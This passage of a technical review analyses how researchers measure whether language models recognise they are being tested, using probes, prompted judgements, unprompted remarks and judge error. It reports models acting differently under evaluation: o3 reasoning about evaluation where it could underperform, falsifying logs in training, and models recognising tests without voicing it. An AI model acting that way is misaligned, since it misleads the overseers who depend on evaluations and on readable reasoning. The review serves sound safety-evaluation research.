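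### Crossing format with context

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined how much format contributes to results from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chats and treated the probes' success as evidence of evaluation awareness. Format can confound the model's own answers about being tested as well as a probe's labels.

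Devbunova varied two properties of a prompt independently. One is its context, meaning whether its purpose is to test a model or to help a user. The other is its format, which is either a rigid benchmark layout, such as a question with four lettered options, or a casual message. This 2×2 design has four groups of prompts:

- **Tests in benchmark format** came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are benchmarks of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic.
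- **Casual deployment prompts** were the opening messages of chats that users had shared on ShareGPT.
- **Deployment prompts in benchmark format** were ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or word problems.
- **Casual tests** were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

The benchmark questions were originally longer than the chat messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113. Devbunova therefore sampled chat messages that matched the questions in length, which left 1,076 of each. The matching covers only these two groups; the rewritten messages are slightly longer and the MuTual lines are shorter.

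The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A standard probe was trained on the benchmark questions and the casual ShareGPT messages, as in earlier work. A paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that each probe labelled "evaluation" at one layer, and results at other layers were similar.

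| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual first lines | Test | Casual | 0% | 100% |
| ShareGPT | Deployment | Casual | 0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting benchmark format, so the same probe's d' varies widely with the groups compared. On the two groups it was trained on, d' is about 5.5 (counting 0% as 0.05% to keep d' finite). With all four groups weighted equally, the hit rate is 49%, the false-alarm rate is 47% and d' is about 0.05. With only the MuTual lines as tests and only the rewritten messages as deployment cases, d' is about −4.9.

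Tone had little effect on the standard probe. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone but kept their layout, the probe still labelled almost none of them "evaluation".

### What the paired probe learned

The paired probe cut the false-alarm rate on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label. But the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. All of the prompts labelled "deployment", and none of those labelled "evaluation", began as ShareGPT messages. A probe that detected the topics ShareGPT users tend to ask about would classify nearly every prompt correctly without any information about testing.

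The probe's test set can't separate these explanations, because it is a fifth of the pool that the training prompts also came from. With a random split, a rewritten message in the test set may have its original among the training prompts.

The casual tests are the weakest of the four groups because each is only the first line of a MuTual dialogue, without the question that follows, and so doesn't test anything. Devbunova describes the group as an approximation. A probe that labels 100% of these lines "evaluation" has more plausibly learned to recognize MuTual dialogues than to recognize that someone is testing the model.

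Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe had seen these sources, and both labelled every prompt "deployment". The standard probe's result is unsurprising, since the requests don't look like benchmark questions. The paired probe's hit rate of zero on the only tests from new sources counts against the claim that it had learned to recognise context in general. But a hit rate at one threshold can't show that the probe has no sensitivity here. It might rate these prompts as more test-like than harmful requests from real users, but the study had no such requests for comparison.

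A better check would hold out whole sources. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did something close to this by training probes for ten Gemma models on a separate collection of prompts and testing them on Devbunova's groups. The best layer of each model gave an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. The probes may therefore detect some information about context even when the source changes, although choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates these figures.

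### Thirty-seven open models

Nayan and colleagues also asked models for their own answers. They gave 500 chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' 2025 benchmark to 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four of the models did significantly better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, or a d' of about 0.8. Human annotators had scored 0.819 in the original study.

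Some of these models classify even most real chats as tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 78.7% of tests and 67.1% of real chats as tests, which gives a d' of about 0.35 and a c of about −0.6.

On Devbunova's prompts, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Scores fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for gemma2-9B-Instruct and from 0.644 to 0.491 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both lower scores are practically at chance, though the paper describes them as below chance. Both models correctly labelled more than 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format, so, like the standard probe, they had mostly been detecting format.

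The MuTual lines count as tests, which complicates the comparison because a judge that sensibly took them for ordinary chat would score lower. If they make up half the tests, a judge that separated everything else perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.75. The fall from 0.714 to 0.622 therefore overstates how much discrimination the models lost. Counting these lines as tests can't explain a score of 0.508, though, since even this judge would score far higher.

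The mix of formats also affects AUROC. A judge that labels prompts as tests based only on benchmark format has an AUROC of 0.5 + (a − b)/2, where a is the share of tests in that format and b is the share of deployment prompts in it. If a is one half and b is two thirds, the judge scores 0.42, which is below chance only because benchmark format is more common among the deployment prompts. An AUROC below 0.5 on such a set is therefore weaker evidence that a judge has tests and deployment reversed than it would be on matched transcripts.

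The model that scored 0.622 was Gemma3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest. On ordinary transcripts, models of up to 2 billion parameters scored near chance. With 5,733 prompts, 0.622 is too high to be sampling error, but it would be odd for such a small model to be the best at recognising tests. The model may have responded to some other difference between the sources.

### Training, size and memory

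Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made more difference than size. Within a model family, it raised AUROC on ordinary transcripts by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07. At that rate, matching the largest gain from instruction tuning would take more than 200 times as many parameters. Letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

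Part of the gain from instruction tuning may have little to do with recognising tests. A base model, which has had no such training, often answers direct questions badly on any subject, so its low AUROC could come from difficulty answering yes-or-no questions about a transcript.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady improvement with size either. Eleven open models classified 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. Half were evaluation prompts and half were deployment prompts. Accuracy in the Gemma 2 family fell from 77% with 2 billion parameters to 61% with 9 billion and 51% with 27 billion. Yet the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B was among the best models on Nayan and colleagues' ordinary transcripts, with an AUROC of 0.693.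 Accuracy near 50% can come from an extreme threshold as well as from poor discrimination, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they do show that a score on one set of prompts is a poor guide to performance on another.

A model might also recognise a benchmark because it saw the questions in training. To check for this, Manek gave each model the first 60% of a question and compared its continuation with the real ending. The continuations were poor matches. Manek also measured how predictable the questions were to the models, and they were less predictable than similar questions from the same dataset. Neither result suggests that the models had memorised the questions. The checks can't rule out a more general familiarity with how AI researchers write tests, which a model could pick up from papers and forum posts.

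### Six measures that barely agree

If evaluation awareness were a single ability, models that did well on one measure of it would tend to do well on others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models, including AUROC on ordinary transcripts, AUROC on Devbunova's prompts and the performance of linear probes. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. The correlation between the two AUROCs was −0.18, so a model's score on ordinary transcripts barely predicted its score on Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from context.

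The significant correlation, −0.79, was between AUROC on ordinary transcripts and how much a model's compliance with harmful requests changed when the researchers reframed the requests, for example as hypothetical. Models that were better at spotting tests were less affected by framing. The correlation was −0.77 after adjusting for size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that there are at least three weakly related kinds of evaluation awareness. The low correlations fit that view, but measurement problems would produce them too. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.35 doesn't reach significance, and scores on Devbunova's prompts may depend as much on how a model responds to MuTual lines as on anything to do with testing. It is safer to conclude that one of these scores can't substitute for another.

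### When format is good evidence

One could reply that a question's format is good evidence that it is a test. If most multiple-choice questions that reach a model come from benchmarks, it is reasonable for the model to treat them as tests. People also recognise an exam by its layout. If a model behaves differently in tests, developers have reason to worry whichever cue it relies on.

The reply is right that using a cue is not itself a mistake, but how strongly the cue justifies reporting a test depends on how common tests are. Suppose 90% of tests and 5% of real requests are multiple-choice questions. A model that relied on this cue alone would have a d' of about 2.9. But if tests make up 1% of traffic, only 15% of the multiple-choice questions are tests, and a model that reported a test each time it saw one would usually be wrong.

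The cue also has to be present in the tests that matter, but safety tests such as the UK institute's sabotage scenarios are long simulated work sessions without lettered options. A model that recognises tests only by benchmark format would not recognise these, however high its d' on exam questions. That d' is therefore little help to a developer who wants to know whether a model will recognise a realistic simulation as a test.

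Even an explicit statement about testing doesn't determine how a model should answer. Li and colleagues describe a task that asked a model to build a profit forecast in a spreadsheet and included a note that its final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical work, reasoning that real jobs also involve review.

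Nayan and colleagues modified prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset by adding a passage that described the assistant as undergoing testing. The share of prompts that Phi-4 classified as tests rose by 64.5 percentage points among tests and by 80 points among deployment prompts. The scoring counts deployment prompts classified as tests as errors, but those answers matched the added passage. Because both rates rose, the passage acted much like a lower threshold for classifying a prompt as a test.

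Surface changes can affect behaviour as well as answers. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to look more like real use while keeping the task the same. Across the models tested, honesty rose by 12.63%, deception fell by 25.49% and refusals rose by 12.82%. Developers therefore have reason to care about surface cues even if those cues never lead a model to believe it is being tested. But the paper used a linear probe to score how realistic the prompts were, and Devbunova's results show that such a score may largely track format, so the probe can't establish that greater realism caused the changes in behaviour.

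### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

Souly and colleagues separate two sources of suspicion in simulated work sessions. Task-driven awareness comes from what the model has to do, such as research that would make other models easier to control. Environment-driven awareness comes from how real the surroundings seem, including the user's messages and the tools' output.

Their results show that models mentioned testing less often during general research tasks than during safety-related tasks in the same simulation. On the same sabotage tasks, models mentioned testing less often in the institute's simulation than in the original version of Petri.

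Suppose a high-stakes task adds one unit of evidence that a session is a test, a simulated environment adds half a unit, and the model says "test" when the total exceeds one unit. The spread of the total is one unit in every case.

| Session | Average evidence | Called a test |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task, real | 0 | 16% |
| Routine task, simulated | 0.5 | 31% |
| High-stakes task, real | 1 | 50% |
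| High-stakes task, simulated | 1.5 | 69% |

Comparing the high-stakes simulation with routine real work gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.5, but comparing it with real work at the same stakes gives 0.5. Two thirds of the apparent sensitivity therefore comes from the difference in tasks.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the same tasks occur in deployment, they will raise the same suspicion there, so the model's behaviour in the test will still represent its behaviour in real use. Kissane and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged real chats with harmful requests less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, which shows that a model's suspicion can vary with the content of real transcripts.

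The argument holds only if models are given such tasks in deployment, which may mostly not happen yet. It may also stop holding over time. If companies start routinely giving models sensitive research, a later model may learn that such work is usually real and become less suspicious of it. A test of today's model would then be weaker evidence of how that later model behaves. Environment-driven awareness is a problem in either case, because real users and tools don't leave the traces of a simulation. Both of Ahlqvist and colleagues' techniques for making tests more realistic change only the environment, not the task.

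### What the deployment cases should share with the tests

In a hearing experiment, the trials without a tone are called noise trials. Here, deployment transcripts are the noise trials, and which ones to use depends on what the researcher wants to know.

To find out whether a model can recognise a particular test, researchers should compare the test transcripts with deployment transcripts that involve the same kinds of tasks, similar stakes and equally sensitive content. The two sets should also match in format, length, number of turns, tool use and which model wrote the responses. The only remaining differences should be ones that real tests of this kind could not avoid, such as invented tool output. Each set should draw on several sources, and researchers should reserve some of these for the final measurement so that recognising a dataset isn't mistaken for recognising a test.

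Researchers can match test and deployment transcripts too closely. A transcript contains only traces of its purpose, and if a researcher removed every trace, tests and deployment would look identical. Every judge would then have a d' of zero, even one that was good at recognising ordinary tests. A low d' on closely matched transcripts is therefore evidence that the test is realistic, but poor evidence that the model cannot recognise tests in general.

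A researcher who wants to measure how well a model distinguishes the tests it actually receives from its real work should leave the natural differences between them in place, including format. Both sets then have to be representative samples. Real traffic is harder to obtain than benchmarks because most of it is private. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their public deployment transcripts are unlikely to match any one company's traffic, so their AUROCs only approximate how well a model would separate tests from its own real use.

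## Remarks about being tested that nobody asked for

Companies often report how frequently a new model remarked on being tested during its safety tests. These unprompted remarks are easy to collect because the transcripts already exist, and they show what the model wrote while it was working. Usually a second language model reads the transcripts and flags any that contain such a remark. This second model is also called a judge, but here it only looks for remarks and doesn't decide whether a transcript is a test.

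### From recognition to a flagged remark

A test is counted only if the model recognises it as a test and mentions this where researchers can read it, and the judge flags the remark. A model that recognises 90% of tests and mentions 30% of those has the same 27% rate as one that recognises 30% and mentions 90% of those.

A model can become more likely to mention a test even when its recognition of the test hasn't changed. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a question test to successive versions of its o3 model from one stretch of training. The instructions told the model explicitly that it was being evaluated. In one variant, scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common over training only in the first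 variant, where the model had an incentive to underperform. Recognition can't explain the difference, because both variants disclosed the evaluation.

How often a model mentions being tested also depends on how much it writes. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models without written reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, though their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested. In the UK institute's study, GPT-5 had a rate of zero, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning, and it wrote less than the other models when it used tools.

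These losses affect d' and c differently. If a model leaves out only its weaker suspicions, c rises and d' stays the same. But if it leaves out half of its suspicions at random, H and FA both halve. For a model with d' = 2 and c = 0, H would fall from 84% to 42% and FA from 16% to 8%, giving a d' of 1.2 and a c of 0.8. So even when researchers know both rates, the d' of unprompted remarks can understate how well a model recognises tests.

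### Half as many remarks

Only the hit rates are known for the UK institute's two Claude models. Without written reasoning, the hit rate was 12.7% for the pre-release Opus 4.5 and 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about 0.5 in z(H). With reasoning, the rates were 17.1% and 36.3%, a difference of 0.6. Since z(H) = d'/2 − c, a lower d' or a higher c for Opus 4.5 would explain the gap equally well. The institute's judge scanned only test transcripts, so there is no false-alarm rate with which to tell these explanations apart.

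Suppose Sonnet made such remarks in 2% of comparable real sessions. Two very different versions of Opus would then fit the data:

| Model | H | FA (assumed) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 2% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Opus, if it discriminates less well | 12.7% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Opus, if it only has a stricter threshold | 12.7% | 0.5% | 1.4 | 1.9 |

To tell these apart, researchers would have to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 2% from one of 0.5%. A hundred real sessions would be too few, because they would expect only two remarks at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower. A thousand sessions would give about 20 and 5 remarks, respectively.

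The prompted results favour the stricter-threshold explanation. When asked, Opus was at least as good as Sonnet at separating the sabotage tests from real sessions, which would be surprising if its sensitivity had fallen by a third. This isn't proof, because Opus might recognise tests in hindsight that it missed while working, and the stakes alone could have set the sabotage scenarios apart from routine coding.

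The institute's way of counting lowers both rates. The simulator could rewind a conversation and try again, and often did so after the model refused or remarked on testing. The rates average over the branches, so a conversation with a remark in one branch and none in the other counts as half. Suppose the simulator rewinds once after each remark and the chance of a remark is the same in every branch. A model that makes remarks in 40% of branches would then get a rate of 28%, and a model that makes them in 20% would get 12%. The difference in z(H) would still be about 0.6, so this kind of rewinding wouldn't explain the gap between Opus and Sonnet.

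The institute found a larger divergence in the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of tests that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these results from Anthropic's system card, the company's report on the new model's abilities and safety.

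If sensitivity had improved and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, both figures would have risen. So if both kinds of report draw on the same evidence, at least one threshold must have moved. The change may not be limited to the threshold for unprompted remarks. The 45.5% figure is also only a hit rate, so part of it may reflect Opus 4.6 having become more willing to answer "yes".

### Changes during training

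Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked on alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training. This part used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to improve o3's capabilities, but it included no alignment tasks. The rate of these remarks in capability tests stayed at zero.

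z(H) increased by about 1.2, more than twice the difference between the two Claude models. According to OpenAI, the model did not get significantly better over the same period at telling real transcripts from tests when asked afterwards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore suggest that the model's propensity may have changed rather than its capability, which in this report's terms means a lower threshold. Sensitivity could still have improved slightly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

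Longer reasoning could also produce more remarks by giving the model more room for them. OpenAI checked this for what it calls metagaming, a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. In a test that gave the model a chance to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

In the same test, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which of these happened.

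Li and colleagues cite a rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of remarks from 20% to 80% over training, an increase in z(H) of about 1.7. Neither this figure nor the one for o3 comes with a rate on real traffic. Most versions of a model in training never reach users, so they have no real traffic to score. Researchers could instead give each version the openings of real conversations and run the same judge on its replies.

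### What system cards reported in 2026

Anthropic's system cards from February to June 2026 don't show a steady trend in how often models remark, unprompted, that they are being tested. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the Opus 4.6 card, which reports fewer of these remarks than for Opus 4.5. The card adds that other analyses complicate this result because the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Thezvi predicted that later Opus models would get better at making this distinction and mention it less, partly because the answer would be obvious to them.

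*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that these remarks then rose by about 30% over Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to more refusals and to new phrasing in them, not to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. A relative increase of 30% is also a small shift on the z scale. Going from 10% to 13%, for example, would raise z(H) by less than 0.2.

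In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 showed "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, says that Anthropic found more remarks about being tested than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It adds that data from the Petri auditing tool suggested the opposite, but that Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong.

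In June, Anthropic described the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested by Claude Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models". Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, and says the model does not always put them into words.

All of these comparisons are between models on tests. The rate at which the same judge flags remarks about being tested in real traffic would help to show whether Sonnet 5 recognises tests better than earlier models or just mentions them more readily.

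### Remarks in real traffic

OpenAI has published such a rate for GPT-5.2. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) ran the same judge on about 299,000 real ChatGPT transcripts and on several sets of tests. The judge looked for reasoning in which the model identified the conversation as an alignment evaluation. In separate calls, they also showed GPT-5.2 the transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation.

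| Transcripts | Remark in reasoning | Called an evaluation when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 0.018% | 5.38% |
| Simulated deployment | 0.007% | 5.12% |
| Scheming tests | 26.80% | 99.99% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1.20% | 100% |
| Capability tests | 0% | 98.9–100% |

Scheming tests let a model act covertly against instructions, and reward-hacking tests let it earn credit without doing the task properly. When scheming tests are compared with real use, GPT-5.2's remarks have a d' of about 3 and a c of about 2.1. For reward-hacking tests, d' is about 1.3 and c about 2.9. The remarks therefore carry a good deal of information about whether the model is in one of these tests, but it makes them only when the evidence is strong.

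Random omission can't explain the low rates. If GPT-5.2 mentioned a random share of what it recognised, the rates for scheming tests and real use would have fallen by the same factor. But remarks were about four times rarer than positive answers to the direct question in scheming tests, and about 300 times rarer in real use. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. The direct question covers any evaluation, while the count of remarks covers only alignment evaluations. Many of the direct question's false alarms were users informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments, which aren't alignment evaluations. The narrower definition also helps explain why the rate of remarks was zero in capability tests.

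The material isn't matched either. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations rarely resemble a scheming test, so a d' of 3 partly reflects the difference in tasks. The simulated deployment is a much closer match because it resamples only the last response of real conversations. Remarks were rarer there than in real use, with roughly 21 in the simulation and 54 in real traffic, so they no longer indicated a test when the test consisted of real users' messages.

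Donnelly and colleagues found a far higher false-alarm rate in an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read only the model's reasoning, without the prompt, the final answer or the name of the dataset. It labeled separately whether the model reasoned that the user's purpose was to evaluate it and whether the model reasoned that the question looked like a test question. The researchers used 15 sets of tests, and they represented deployment with prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The judge read about 200 transcripts from each.

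| Prompts | User is evaluating the model | Looks like a test question |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real use) | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0% | 34.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.5% | 43.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| SG-Bench (harmful requests with jailbreaks) | 29.5% | 6.0% |

A study that ran only HarmBench would report that Qwen suspected an evaluation in 14% of cases. But Qwen also suspected one in 9.5% of cases with real prompts from WildChat, which gives a d' of about 0.2, and with 200 transcripts in each set the difference could easily be chance. In nine of the 15 test sets, Qwen suspected an evaluation less often than it did on WildChat. The average over all 15 is 9.4%, for a d' of about zero. Remarks about test questions distinguished exam-style benchmarks from real prompts better, with a d' of 1.0 for MMLU and 1.3 for TruthfulQA,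 but the format of those benchmarks also makes them easy to recognize as tests.

Some of the false alarms may be reasonable. Some of WildChat's anonymous users tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and doing that is arguably testing the model. The false-alarm rates were 9.5% for Qwen and 0.018% for GPT-5.2, which differ by a factor of more than 500. The models, judges, definitions and users all differed too, so a false-alarm rate from one study can't be used for another study that didn't measure its own.

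### The judge as a second observer

A judge that looks for remarks is itself an observer with a sensitivity and a criterion. It has to decide whether "they may check this later" counts, and it makes both kinds of error. If t is the true share of transcripts with a remark, q the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of other transcripts that it wrongly flags, then

observed rate = t × q + (1 − t) × f

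Suppose a model remarks on testing in 5% of transcripts, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The observed rate is then 4.5% + 2.85%, or 7.35%, which is almost 1.5 times the true rate, and 39% of the flagged transcripts contain no remark. A model that never mentioned testing would still have an observed rate of 3%.

Many published rates are in this range. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied whether 15 models acknowledged hints about what a user preferred. Its judge flagged evaluation awareness in 2.7% of transcripts when the hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came from a tool. For 11 of the models, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition. The paper allows for judge error, which could account for much of such low rates. If the judge's false-positive rate is the same in both conditions,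 it can't be much above 0.9%, so most of the 2.7% would be correct flags, but the false-positive rate might differ.

Judge errors also distort d'. Suppose a model makes remarks in 20% of tests and 1% of deployment cases, which gives a d' of 1.5. The judge that catches 90% of remarks and wrongly flags 3% of other transcripts would flag 20.4% of tests and 3.9% of deployment cases, reducing the apparent d' to 0.9. A stricter judge that catches only 60% of remarks but wrongly flags 0.1% of other transcripts would flag 12.1% and 0.7%, giving a d' of 1.3. The two judges are about equally good at detecting remarks, but the stricter one gives a better estimate because remarks are rare in deployment and wrong flags can easily outnumber them.

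The problem is more serious if the judge errs more often on tests than on real transcripts. Safety tests often involve audits, monitors or other AI systems, so a model doing the task as instructed will write about evaluation, which the judge may mistake for a remark about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues had to give their judge extra examples for one benchmark because Qwen's task was to assess another AI's answer. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of tests and 0.5% of real transcripts, a model that never mentioned being tested would appear to have a d' of 0.7. The rate of 0.018% in ChatGPT traffic shows that OpenAI's judge rarely flags ordinary conversations by mistake, but it doesn't show how often the judge wrongly flags scheming tests.

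Souly and colleagues checked only the flagged transcripts, which can remove wrong flags but can't find missed remarks. Donnelly and colleagues checked both kinds. One of them read 35 flagged and 15 unflagged transcripts and agreed with the judge on 47 of the 50. All three disagreements were about flagged transcripts, so 91% of the flags were right. None of the unflagged transcripts contained a remark, but with only 15 checked, the judge could plausibly still miss remarks in up to 18% of unflagged transcripts. If a judge flagged 100 of 1,000 transcripts, that rate would mean about 160 missed remarks among the other 900. None of the 50 transcripts came from WildChat, so the check provides little evidence about errors on real use.

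A judge's errors can change as the model changes. OpenAI found, through extensive manual review, that during training o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight from outside the scenario. A judge that didn't recognize this usage would miss more remarks later in training and understate the increase in them. Using several judges may not help. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that the evaluators in that card came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

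### Considering a test and concluding that it is one

A model that writes "this could be a test, but I should treat it as real" has considered that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. Souly and colleagues count such remarks, including purely hypothetical ones. They note that models often then do the task and later reason confidently as if the deployment were real. When they measured belief separately, Opus was sometimes unsure whether the scenario was real but rarely challenged the user outright.

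The count also includes suspicions of social engineering, meaning an attempt to trick the model into doing harm. A model with this suspicion may think it is dealing with a real attacker, which is almost the opposite of thinking it is in a test. So 12.7% and 26.5% are the rates of any of these suspicions, and the rates of concluding that the scenario was a test must be lower.

Which remarks to count is in effect another threshold, and here the researchers set it. The following made-up model has a d' of 1.2 throughout:

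| What counts as a report | Tests | Deployment | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of a possible test, even if the model then rejects it | 30% | 4.2% | 1.1 |
| The model leaves the possibility open or accepts it | 16% | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| The model concludes that it is in a test | 5% | 0.2% | 2.2 |

Two laboratories could therefore report rates of 30% and 5% for the same model on the same tests. The strictest definition isn't always the best, since the possibility of being tested may change a model's behaviour even if the model never concludes whether it is being tested. But a comparison between models is meaningful only if it uses the same definition for each.

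### The missing experiment

To calculate d' and c for unprompted remarks, researchers would need the same model to complete tests and real sessions that match in task, stakes and format. The UK institute's real coding sessions and their simulated re-enactments would be suitable, though only for routine work.

A single judge would then read the model's reasoning and output from both sets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The judge would need to ignore traces of the simulation itself. Hiding the prompts and the tools' replies would help, although the model's own words may still reveal the setting. The judge would score each transcript on a graded scale, according to whether the model never mentions being tested, raises the possibility and rejects it, leaves it open, or firmly concludes that it is being tested. Each cut-off on that scale gives one point on an ROC curve.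 If one model made fewer remarks than another but its points lay on the same curve, the models would differ in their threshold for reporting.

People would also have to check random samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each set, because the judge's errors may differ between tests and real use. Asking the model afterwards whether each transcript came from a test would show how often it doesn't mention tests that it can recognise.

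The number of real sessions needed would depend on how rare the remarks are. A sample of 1,000 sessions would yield about 95 remarks at Qwen's rate on WildChat, while 10,000 would yield about two at GPT-5.2's rate in ChatGPT. For a model like GPT-5.2, only a company with access to its own traffic could measure the false-alarm rate with any precision.

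## What a model represents and what it answers

A model's answers and remarks may leave out distinctions that the model made while computing them. With open models, researchers can check for this by reading the activations. A linear probe turns the activations for each transcript into one score, a weighted sum whose weights the researchers fit so that tests score higher than deployment cases. Researchers can compute an AUROC and a d' for these scores, as they can for the model's answers. This gives two sensitivities for the same transcripts, one for what the model represents and one for what it answers.

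Suppose the probe's d' is 2 but the answers are no better than chance. The distinction is then lost in the readout, the step from internal representation to answer. This could happen in three ways. The model may have a graded preference that separates the cases well, but a threshold so far off that it gives every case the same answer. Its preference may depend mostly on other things and reflect the distinction only weakly. Or its preference may be reversed, so that signs of a test make it less inclined to say "test". Only the first is a matter of criterion, since the other two change the preference's d'.

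### The number behind a yes or no

A language model gives a score to every word it could write next. If it has to answer "yes" or "no" and always takes the higher-scoring word, its answer depends only on the margin, which is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It answers "yes" when the margin is positive, so there is a literal threshold at a margin of zero.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the final activations determine the margin, which determines the answer, so each step can lose information but can't add any. An ideal observer would therefore do at least as well with the activations as with the margin, and at least as well with the margin as with the answer alone.

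The margin, like a probe's score, is a weighted sum of the final activations, but its weights are part of the model. The margin's weights and the probe's weights give two directions in the same space. If the noise is equal in all directions and the best possible direction has a d' of 2, a margin at an angle θ to that direction has a d' of 2 × cos θ.

| Angle to the best direction | d' of the margin | AUROC | Accuracy with the best threshold |
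|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 60° | 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 120° | −1.0 | 0.24 | 50% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of each class. With a bad enough threshold, each of the four models would give the same answer every time and score 50%. Moving the threshold would fix the first model completely and the second partly. It would not help the model at 120°, because that model's answers would have to be swapped, even though its margin carries as much information as the margin of the model at 60°.

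### A threshold 4.6 standard deviations away

Villuri and colleagues found a nearly pure threshold failure in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The model read 1,200 sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions followed, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, usually a reversal such as an added "not". The model answered yes every time, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%.

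Its margins nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, equivalent to a d' of 1.7. The margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it answered yes to even the least convincing conclusion. If the threshold was the only problem, moving it should raise accuracy to Φ(d'/2), or about 80%. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of their 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%.

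A probe on the same model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.964. The separation (d') was 2.28 along the probe's direction and 1.72 along the margin's, so the readout also lost about a quarter of the sensitivity. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the two separations were equal.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the AUROC barely changed. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, which is higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so reasoning probably added information.

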